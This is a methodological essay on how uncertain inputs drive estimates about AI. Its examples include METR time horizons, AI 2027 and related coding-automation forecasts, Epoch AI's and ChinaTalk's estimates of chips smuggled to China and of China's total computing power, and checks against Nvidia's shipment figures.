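The more inputs a model has, the stronger the case for varying them all together. Saltelli (2016) calculates that with ten inputs, one-at-a-time tests leave 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* proves this geometrically. If two inputs have ranges of the same length, their possible combinations fill a square. Changing one input at a time produces points that all lie within the largest circle that fits inside the square. That circle covers 79% of the square's area. With ten inputs, the square becomes a ten-dimensional cube, and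 the largest sphere that fits inside it fills only 0.25% of its volume.

Even so, Saltelli and colleagues found that 42% of the highly cited papers they reviewed did not properly explore the possible combinations of inputs. This doesn't matter if the inputs don't interact. In a simple product like the one for GPT-4.5, changing one input multiplies the result by the same factor whatever the others are, so one-at-a-time tests are good enough.

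### The value that changes the conclusion

When people use an estimate to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model exceeds a legal threshold, they can calculate how much an input would have to change to reverse the answer. Utilization hardly affects whether GPT-4.5 exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. With the median number of chips and days, the model falls below the threshold only if utilization was under 15%, half the low end of the usual range. Utilization does decide the result for the European Commission's example "Model B", which falls below the 10²³ FLOP line at 46% utilization, close to the 50% the Commission assumed.

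Finding this value takes one line of algebra in a simple formula but many runs in a large simulation, especially if the answer changes only when several inputs move together.

### How METR's choices affect a time horizon

In March 2026, METR reviewed how much its time horizons depend on its own choices, after finding a mistake in how it fitted the S-shaped curve for each model. The fitting program had penalized steep curves (a technique called regularization), which made every curve flatter than the data justified.

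The penalty flattens the curve, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon. Most of METR's tasks are short enough for such a model to do, so they fix the left side of the curve, and a flatter curve then falls more slowly on the right and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For weak models, the penalty had mostly lowered the horizon.

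METR then examined other choices that it considered reasonable:

| Choice | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | often a factor of 2 in either direction | not given separately |
| Shape of the curve | down by up to 35% for recent models | up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | little change for most models, down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 | down for most recent models |
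| Correcting for errors in task lengths | down about 30% for leading models, but possibly 0% to 60% | up about 20%, but possibly 0% to 50% |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | down 10% to 15% for recent models | little change |

Most of these changes affect Claude Opus 4.6 more than other models, because it failed so few of METR's tasks.

For this model, METR also found that better performance could produce a lower score. When METR replaced all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve much flatter, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon, however, almost doubled to over two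 hours.

METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. Across the reasonable ones, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. A curve with the same slope for every AI model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with the 12 hours given by a curve that predicts slightly less well.

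Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone, although only about 15% of the tasks are public. Most of the drop came from a few long machine-learning research tasks, including one on which Opus 4.6 always succeeded and its predecessor always failed. Training on the public tasks could explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model is also unusually good at machine-learning research, so METR attributes the drop to the small number of tasks.

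Errors in the task lengths are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest estimated lengths are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to appear among the longest if its length was overestimated.

METR estimated how random error in the task lengths affects the horizon by adding more error, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This lowered the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is unreliable, because adding about as much error as the data already contained sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

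The effects of these changes also overlap. If they were independent, the 40% drop from using private tasks and the 36% drop from correcting task lengths would together reduce 12 hours to about 4 hours 35 minutes. When METR made both changes, it got 5 hours 20 minutes.

METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the results within its published intervals, and that task selection is still the largest source of uncertainty. But the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so staying inside it is a weak test. The lowest combined figures, a little over 5 hours, are at the bottom of that interval or just below it. Most of the changes also lower the 50% horizon, which suggests the published 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low.

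### Forecasts of when AI will automate coding

Forecasts of AI capabilities involve more steps of calculation than estimates for existing models, and one uncertain input can shift the predicted date by decades. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is an early example. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, then predicted when developers would have that much, allowing for better algorithms. Her median date for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's was 2050.

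A later model by Tom Davidson used the same starting point and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. It originally gave a date of 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and updating those inputs moved the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from METR's time horizons instead of the brain. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) provided the dates for the scenario's first major milestone, a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.

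The simpler of their two models starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 working years, or 20,000 hours, which is 16.3 doublings away. He gave a 45% chance that every doubling would take equally long, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that doublings would get slower.

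If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, the time needed for n doublings is:

T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) ÷ a

As *n* grows, this approaches *T* ÷ *a*, so the time horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. The table varies only *a* and leaves out any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

| Reduction with each doubling | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
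|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | never |
| 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

### The critique of *AI 2027* and the reply

The original model used exactly 10% for every simulation with shrinking doublings. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who examined the code, makes this one of the main objections in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). titotal calls the percentage one of the most influential inputs in the model and found no explanation for the choice. The starting horizon matters little when doublings shrink, because the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. Another critic changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035.

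The shape of the curve also matters. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and found that they fit almost equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months.

titotal also found that one calculation had no direct effect on the result. In their second model, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to predict when AI would match the best humans. The curve pointed to 2026, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. A reader who changed the RE-Bench scores would therefore have seen no change in the forecast.

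In a comment on titotal's critique, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several corrections and awarded titotal $500. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought titotal's alternative was less plausible. They also argued that a forecast should include important factors even when there is little data about them, because leaving them out is also an assumption. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

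Both sides have a point. Assuming that doublings never get faster is also a guess about the future. But a guess that can move the date by years needs a range of its own, and Lifland had added one in an update of May 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic list how much each change in that update moved the median date:

| Change | Time-horizon model | RE-Bench model |
|---|---|---|
| Better account of diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
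| Shrinking doublings become more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Higher starting share for software | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New forecast of staff growth | no change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of compute growth | no change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shrink | 1 month later | 1 month later |

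Overall, the median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first model and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second. The separate changes don't add up exactly to these totals because each result comes from 5,000 random simulations.

Giving an input a range mostly widens the forecast, since some draws make the date earlier and others make it later. The median can stay almost the same even if the input is very influential, so the last row doesn't show that titotal was wrong about the 10% figure.

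The authors later found a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. In one example, the speed-up halfway to that milestone should have been 1.87 but came out as 3.06. The error moved the median by about nine months, more than most of the changes in the table, and no test of the inputs would have exposed it.

### The revised model

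AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025. With every input at its median, the superhuman coder arrived in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old time-horizon model with shrinking doublings. AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI doing AI research | 2 years |
| New values for other inputs, mainly about time horizons | 1 year |
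| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year |

Most of the delay therefore came from changes to the model, and new evidence about AI played a smaller part. The group says the same of its overall views.

The pace of doublings still strongly affected the forecast. With Kokotajlo's inputs, assuming a constant doubling time instead of a shrinking one delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder, a similar milestone, by five years, to 2034. Using the shorter doubling time of about four months seen in recent models moved the date forward to 2030.

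METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports an even larger effect. Changing only the input that controls how much easier or harder each doubling becomes could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 inputs instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. Its median date for AI doing 99% of AI research and development is 2032.

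METR tested each input while drawing the others at random from their ranges, so the test wasn't limited to combinations near the centre. Two inputs mattered most. One controls how quickly further software improvements become harder to find, and the other is the efficiency gain needed to raise the share of automated work from 50% to 73%.

A gain of more than 37-fold would move the median date into 2036, and METR's range for that input is about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. Setting the other input near the top of its range gives a date of only 2034. METR concludes that a date after 2036 would require high values of both inputs. A test that changes one input at a time from its middle value could easily miss this combination.

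### Four curves through the same data

A 2026 reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested the shape of the curve more systematically. It estimated each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together, then fitted four trends to ability over time. A straight line in ability means time horizons double at a constant rate. With the quadratic and power-law curves, the doublings speed up, while the saturating curve levels off.

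All four fitted METR's data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for future 50% horizons:

| Trend | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
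| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | not given | almost never | not given |

The curves give dates that differ by ten months for a one-month time horizon and by more than two and a half years for a 125-year horizon, even without the saturating curve. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were right, so none includes this difference. The intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

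METR staff replied that the other curves would probably fit worse if the analysis included models from before 2024. The author then added METR's older results and found that all four curves still fit about equally well, although the older models followed a visibly different trend. So more past data may not settle the question.

The reanalysis also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR ignored differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. METR staff disagreed because METR fits its curve to the results of both hard and easy tasks. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave 5 minutes for a random task and about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty. The author withdrew the description of METR's method, but the gap between the estimates remains partly unexplained. A METR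 statistician's own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and he suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

This dispute has a smaller effect on the forecasts than on the horizons themselves. Switching from a typical task to a random one delays the predicted dates for 80% horizons by 10 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

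### Publishing the inputs that matter

Estimators should publish the most influential inputs next to the headline figure. For GPT-4.5, they would state that the number of chips accounts for 57% of the uncertainty and that the total is above 10²⁶ FLOP unless utilization was below about 15%. A forecast based on time horizons should give both the date if the doubling time stays constant and the date if it shrinks.

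Readers should also be able to change those inputs. AI Futures Project offers an interactive version of its model, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) it added a much simpler one with three inputs. The simple model uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate:

Months to the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

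Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. The other values in this table also come from AI Futures Project:

| Input changed | Months to the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound | 44 |
| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
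| Final uplift of 32 | 25 |

The present uplift matters more than the final one. Researchers can also measure present uplift now, whereas nobody can yet measure what time horizon an automated coder would need. This is one reason the group now gives more weight to uplift than to time horizons.

The group found that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which they considered mildly encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three forecasts, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

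An interactive page lets readers change only the inputs its designers included. Readers also need the code to find programming errors or calculations that don't affect the result. Lifland and Jurkovic had published their code, which is how titotal discovered that the simulation never used the RE-Bench curve.

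## Comparing estimates built by separate routes

Agreement between estimates, such as AI Futures Project's three forecasts, is good evidence only if the estimates describe the same quantity and share no inputs. The estimators must also have finished their estimates before comparing them, and the ranges must be narrow enough that the estimates could have disagreed.

Two estimates that share an input can agree even when both are wrong. CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed 850 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI relied mainly on the company's power disclosures to estimate that it was running chips with the computing power of 781,000 H100e. One of Epoch AI's two checks on this estimate multiplied the same 850 megawatts by the computing power per megawatt at another data centre, which gave 734,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that the 850 megawatts covers only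 computing equipment, and if it also covered cooling, both results would be too high but could still agree.

The second check used CoreWeave's revenue. Epoch AI assumed that customers paid $2 an hour for an H100 or H200 and $3 for a Blackwell chip, and that they rented 80% of the available chip time. The estimated fleet would have earned about $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. This is better evidence than the first check, because a misreading of the megawatts would not have changed the reported revenue. The result still depends on the assumed prices and rental rate. If customers had rented only 70% of the chip time, the calculated revenue would have been $4.3 billion.

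Estimators can also produce agreement unintentionally. An estimator will search their first answer for mistakes if it is three times a colleague's, but will probably stop looking if the two match. Finalizing both estimates before comparing them prevents this.

### Smuggled chips, counted at both ends

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought chips in anyway. Epoch AI estimated how many by two routes. The diversion route counts chips that went missing from legal channels, and the resale route counts chips on the Chinese market. Every smuggled chip leaves the legal supply chain and is delivered to someone in China, so the two routes should give about the same total if both are right.

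The diversion route starts from indictments and press investigations. Using the middle of each of Epoch AI's ranges gives a rough version of the calculation:

| Step | Operation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that prosecutors or journalists believe were diverted or missing | sum of the cases | 282,000 |
| Allow for chips that may not have reached China | case by case | 191,000 |
| Allow for false or exaggerated allegations | × 0.80 | 153,000 |
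| Allow for smuggling that nobody detected | ÷ 0.25 | 612,000 |

The full simulation, which draws from the whole of each range, has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Two cases make up nine-tenths of the first row. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Epoch AI counts between half and all of it. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Epoch AI counts anywhere from none to all of these chips.

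The last step, which assumes a 25% detection rate, affects the estimate most. Epoch AI chose that rate partly by analogy with the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects detection to be easier than for some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. A detection rate of 10% would raise the last row of the table to 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would lower it to 191,000. Epoch AI's main text gives 80% as the upper end of its range, but a note gives 60%, and at that rate the lowest figure would be 255,000.

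The resale route starts from news reports about sellers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores a month later. Epoch AI uses such reports to simulate the sellers and their volumes. Some buyers arrange their own imports instead, so Epoch AI assumes that sellers handle about 82% of the chips and scales up the total to include the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

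The two medians differ by a factor of 1.3, less than expected from ranges this wide. If both intervals are right and their errors are independent, the medians should differ by more than a factor of 1.9 about half the time. The comparison was therefore unlikely to reveal even a large mistake. If the resale figure had been twice as high, the medians would have differed by a factor of 2.6, and errors of the stated size would produce a gap at least that large nearly a third of the time.

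The two routes also share some evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, but they account for only about 6% of the chips on the diversion list. The overlap may be larger, because the Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips in mid-2025, and some of those may have been in the servers in the Supermicro case. The same team built both estimates, so nobody had to commit to one result before seeing the other.

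### Averaging the draws or mixing them

Epoch AI combined the two routes into an estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Each run of the simulation takes a draw from each route and averages the two, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging usually combines a very high draw from one route with a more ordinary draw from the other, so the combined interval is proportionally narrower. Its top is 5.5 times its bottom, compared with about 9 times for diversion and 10 times for resale.

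The average also has a higher median than one might expect, close to the resale median even though diversion has more weight. Both distributions have means above their medians, so averaging the draws moves the combined median towards those means. Averaging the logarithms of the draws would avoid this.

A mixture works differently. Each run picks one of the two routes at random and uses only that route's draw, so nothing cancels.

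| Method | Median H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's published blend | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Average of the draws | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.5 million |
| Average of the logarithms | 590,000 | 270,000 to 1.3 million |
| Mixture | 590,000 | 190,000 to 1.9 million |

Only the first row is Epoch AI's. The other rows come from fitting a lognormal distribution to the estimate from each of Epoch's two routes, then combining the two with 60% of the weight on the diversion route. This method happens to reproduce the published combined estimate almost exactly.

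Suppose one person is certain that a warehouse holds 100 chips and another is certain that it holds 1,000. Averaging their estimates gives 550 with no uncertainty, although both people would reject that number. A mixture of the two estimates gives an even chance of 100 or 1,000.

Averaging is reasonable when both routes are sound but imprecise and their errors have separate causes, as when two people measure the same room with different tapes. A mixture is better when one route may be wrong in a way that its interval doesn't cover. The resale route could be wrong in this way if many sellers advertised stock they didn't have.

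Averaging separate draws narrows the interval whether or not the errors are independent. For example, averaging the diversion estimate with an exact copy of itself would shrink the interval from 180,000–1.6 million to about 260,000–1.3 million without adding any information.

For smuggling, some narrowing of the range is fair because the share of diversion that investigators detect has little to do with how many chips a seller in Shenzhen handles. But averaging the draws narrows the range as if the two routes were fully independent, and they aren't. This affects the low end most. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that smugglers brought in more than 300,000 H100e. The averaged draws give about a 6% chance that the total was lower, and the mixture gives about 16%.

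### Estimates with a common ancestor

Two other groups have estimated the number of smuggled chips, and their results appear to support Epoch AI's. The earliest estimate is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of around 140,000.

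CNAS simulated two ways of smuggling chips into China. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers outside China and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, place large orders with server makers, and pass on some of the chips. CNAS drew its evidence from six news outlets and a search of Chinese online marketplaces. The search found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

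Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk in 2026, uses the CNAS median as its figure for 2024. For 2025 Zakaria ran a similar simulation, and his total for smuggled chips was 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI took the method for its resale route from CNAS, as well as the range for the number of sellers in 2024 and, for the most part, the range for chips per seller. If CNAS misjudged the market in 2024, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

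The later evidence overlaps too. News of the Supermicro case led Zakaria to raise his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, and the same case is the largest item in Epoch AI's diversion route. Epoch AI also thanks Zakaria and both CNAS researchers for feedback. Getting feedback is good practice, but it means the groups didn't work in isolation.

A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of agreement. If N equally uncertain estimates have errors with a correlation of r between each pair, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this number of independent estimates:

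N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Three estimates with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair are worth about as much as 1.5 independent estimates. If the correlation is 0.8, they are worth only 1.15, so the second and third add almost nothing. Nobody has measured the correlation for the smuggling estimates, but for 2024 it is 1 between CNAS and ChinaTalk, because they use the same number. The diversion estimate is the most independent of the group, since it depends largely on an indictment that didn't exist when CNAS published its estimate.

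### Customs records and later news

Customs records provide evidence largely independent of these estimates. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares both countries' figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case imply a price of about $17,700 per H100e. At that price, the gap would represent about 180,000 H100e if smuggled AI servers explained all of it. This figure covers trade through only one country, so it is more useful as a rough minimum than as a test of the total.

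Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains that customs offices don't all record the same thing. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. When a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues attribute much of the trade to AI chips because the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server.

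Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If a megawatt supports 690 H100e using H100s or 1,210 using Blackwell chips, that is 1 million to 1.8 million H100e, well above Epoch AI's median of 660,000. But their figure is from December 2026, almost a year after the end of Epoch AI's period. They also find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, which would buy about 620,000 H100e at the price from the Supermicro case. Adding these to Epoch AI's median gives about 1.3 million, so the two estimates are at least compatible.

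Later news has also changed the inputs to the diversion route. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and now says it has identified "substantially" all of the missing chips, without saying how many were there. Removing Megaspeed would lower the rough diversion calculation from 612,000 to about 434,000 H100e. But Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, which is more than the 157,000 in Epoch AI's whole database, although some may be the same chips. Neither development affects the resale route, which is an advantage of using two separate routes.

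Other investigators can add cases that both routes missed. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace restricted chips, including some that universities acquired.

### Two totals for China's computing power

Zakaria's article estimated all the computing power available to China, including smuggled chips. The next day, ChinaTalk published an article of the same name in which his colleague Nick Corvino estimated the same quantity from the demand side. They worked separately and compared their numbers only after both had finished, which was not true of the smuggling estimates.

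Zakaria added up four sources of supply:

| Source | Median H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

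Corvino quotes this total as 2.7 million and got 2.8 million himself. His calculation has five steps:

1. Chinese AI services, from chatbots to video recommendations, keep 237,000 H100e busy at any moment.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so these services need 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip provides about 2,336 useful hours a year, if it runs for four months at 80% utilization, so training needs another 128,000 H100e.
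4. Together, that makes a minimum of about 558,000 H100e.
5. Only about 20% of the chips that China has bought are in use at any moment, so the total is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or 2.8 million.

Corvino admits that the first step involves a good deal of guesswork. The largest item is 50,000 H100e for businesses that use AI models through their own software. He started with OpenAI's statement that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens a year, which would occupy about 41,000 H100e at 800,000 tokens per H100e-hour. He then added other American companies, relying largely on intuition, and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% of the American total. He is least sure of the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems.

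The last step has the largest effect on the total. Corvino thinks the share of the whole fleet in use could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. At 10% the total is 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it is 1.9 million. Any share from about 12% to 31% would put his total inside Zakaria's 90% interval. That covers almost all of the range Corvino considers plausible, so the near-perfect match between the two estimates adds little evidence that either is right.

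### Whether the demand estimate counts idle chips twice

Corvino defines whole-fleet utilization as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are active at a given moment. That definition requires dividing the number of active chips by 20%, but he divides 558,000, which also includes chips that are waiting for requests or idle between training runs.

Recalculating from Corvino's own figures gives about half the published total of 2.8 million H100e. Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, 298 million H100e-hours of training keep an average of 34,000 H100e busy. Adding the 237,000 that serve users gives 271,000, and dividing by 20% utilization gives about 1.4 million. If China had 2.8 million H100e and 271,000 were busy, utilization would be 9.7%, just below the bottom of Corvino's range.

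His total would stand if the 20% were the share of chips installed and available for work. But then the other 80% of China's chips would be in transit, in storage or not yet online, which would need separate evidence.

The totals may also cover different chips. Zakaria's includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. Corvino counts the work that Chinese companies need done, some of which presumably runs on rented chips, but he scales it up to the chips that China has bought. Without the rented chips, the supply total is about 1.8 million. The agreement then depends on how one resolves both ambiguities:

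| | Demand as published: 2.8 million | Demand without double counting: 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Supply with rented chips: 2.8 million | no difference | factor of 2.1 |
| Supply without rented chips: 1.8 million | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.3 |

If both adjustments are right, the two estimates still agree fairly well, but on a total of 1.4 million to 1.8 million. The original match could therefore have come from two errors in the same direction, a possibility Corvino raised himself.

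A reader of ChinaTalk challenged the first step of the demand estimate. The Chinese government says that the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day, which the reader calculated would require 7.3 million H100e. Corvino's rate of 800,000 tokens per H100e-hour gives the same number, which is 31 times the 237,000 H100e he thinks are busy. His figure would require each H100e to process about 25 million tokens an hour. That may be possible, because chips read text much faster than they write it and small models need less computing per token. But he used the lower rate to calculate business demand, the largest item in his list, and using 25 million instead would reduce that item to almost nothing.

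### What to do when estimates disagree

Comparing estimates starts with checking that they describe the same thing on the same date. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published figures for the capacity of China's data centres differ by a factor of 15. Its own figure, over 24 gigawatts, covers data centres generally, so it can't be compared directly with a count of AI chips.

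Official Chinese figures for AI computing also need converting. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives a total of 788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic for June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s running at their 16-bit speed. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a government speech that gave a total of 1,590 × 10¹⁸ by the end of the year. That is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if the figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic, not far from Zakaria's 1.8 million inside China, but only half as many if it is for 8-bit arithmetic. The research firm IDC had forecast 1,037 × 10¹⁸ for the same date, so the official count may have grown unusually fast or started to include more kinds of computer.

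Adjusting two estimates to use the same method can also widen the gap between them. Zakaria counted the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as 140,000 H100e, but about a third of the chips in that estimate were A100s, each worth about 0.32 H100e. Epoch AI converts the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100e. The same correction lowers Zakaria's smuggling total from 452,000 to about 415,000 H100e, which makes Epoch AI's total 1.6 times as large as Zakaria's instead of 1.5 times.

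Next, the estimator compares the inputs one by one. For chips smuggled in 2025, Epoch AI's comparison of the two estimates gives:

| | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 216,000 | 280,000 | 1.30 |
| H100e per chip | 1.44 | 1.71 | 1.19 |
| Total H100e | 312,000 | 480,000 | 1.54 |

The difference between the estimates comes more from the number of chips than from the type. Epoch AI assumed that Blackwell chips made up about half of the total, a larger share than in ChinaTalk's estimate. The available evidence favours a large share. The Financial Times called the B200 the most sought-after and widely available chip on the black market, and the Supermicro indictment describes shipments of B200s. Neither source gives a percentage for the whole trade.

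Once the estimator knows why the estimates differ, they can pool them, use one by itself, or update one. Pooling makes sense when both routes are sound and rely on mostly separate evidence, as with diversion and resale. Pooling Epoch AI's smuggling estimate with ChinaTalk's would be a mistake, because it would count the CNAS estimate twice. Epoch AI's is the better one to use by itself, since it adds evidence from individual cases to what it took from CNAS, but it needs updating to reflect the news about Megaspeed.

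The estimator should report both figures when they answer different questions. For China, that means giving the roughly 1.8 million H100e inside the country separately from the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Someone studying whether export controls keep chips out of China needs the first figure, while someone studying how much computing Chinese developers can use needs both. The second figure is much less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the low end more likely if press reports are accurate. At the high end, the combined total would be nearly 11 million H100e, and a reader who saw only that total would not know that most of it came from the less certain figure.

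## Testing estimates against disclosures and withheld data

The best test of an estimate is the true figure, if a company publishes it, because two estimates that agree can both be wrong. Nvidia and Amazon have published totals for chips that Epoch AI also estimated. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia were close, but its first estimate for Amazon was almost twice Amazon's total.

### Nvidia's chip counts

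In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said how many Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had shipped through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives totals for the same period by dividing Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices.

| | Model | Nvidia | Model ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | 1.08 |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 0.85 |
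| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | 0.98 |
| Both, in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | 0.93 |

The combined count is only 2% too low because the two errors mostly cancel. The error is larger when measured in H100e because each missing Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100e.

Huang's slide gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but according to the small print, Nvidia was counting each of the two dies in a Blackwell chip as a GPU. The figure was therefore equivalent to 3 million chips, compared with the model's estimate of 2.54 million. A reader who missed the note would have thought the estimate was too low by a factor of 2.4. They would also have thought that Blackwell had outsold Hopper by half, when Nvidia had shipped a quarter fewer Blackwell chips than Hoppers. Rounding can't explain the remaining gap, because the model's 2.54 million chips contain about 5 million dies, and a chief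 executive is more likely to round sales down than up.

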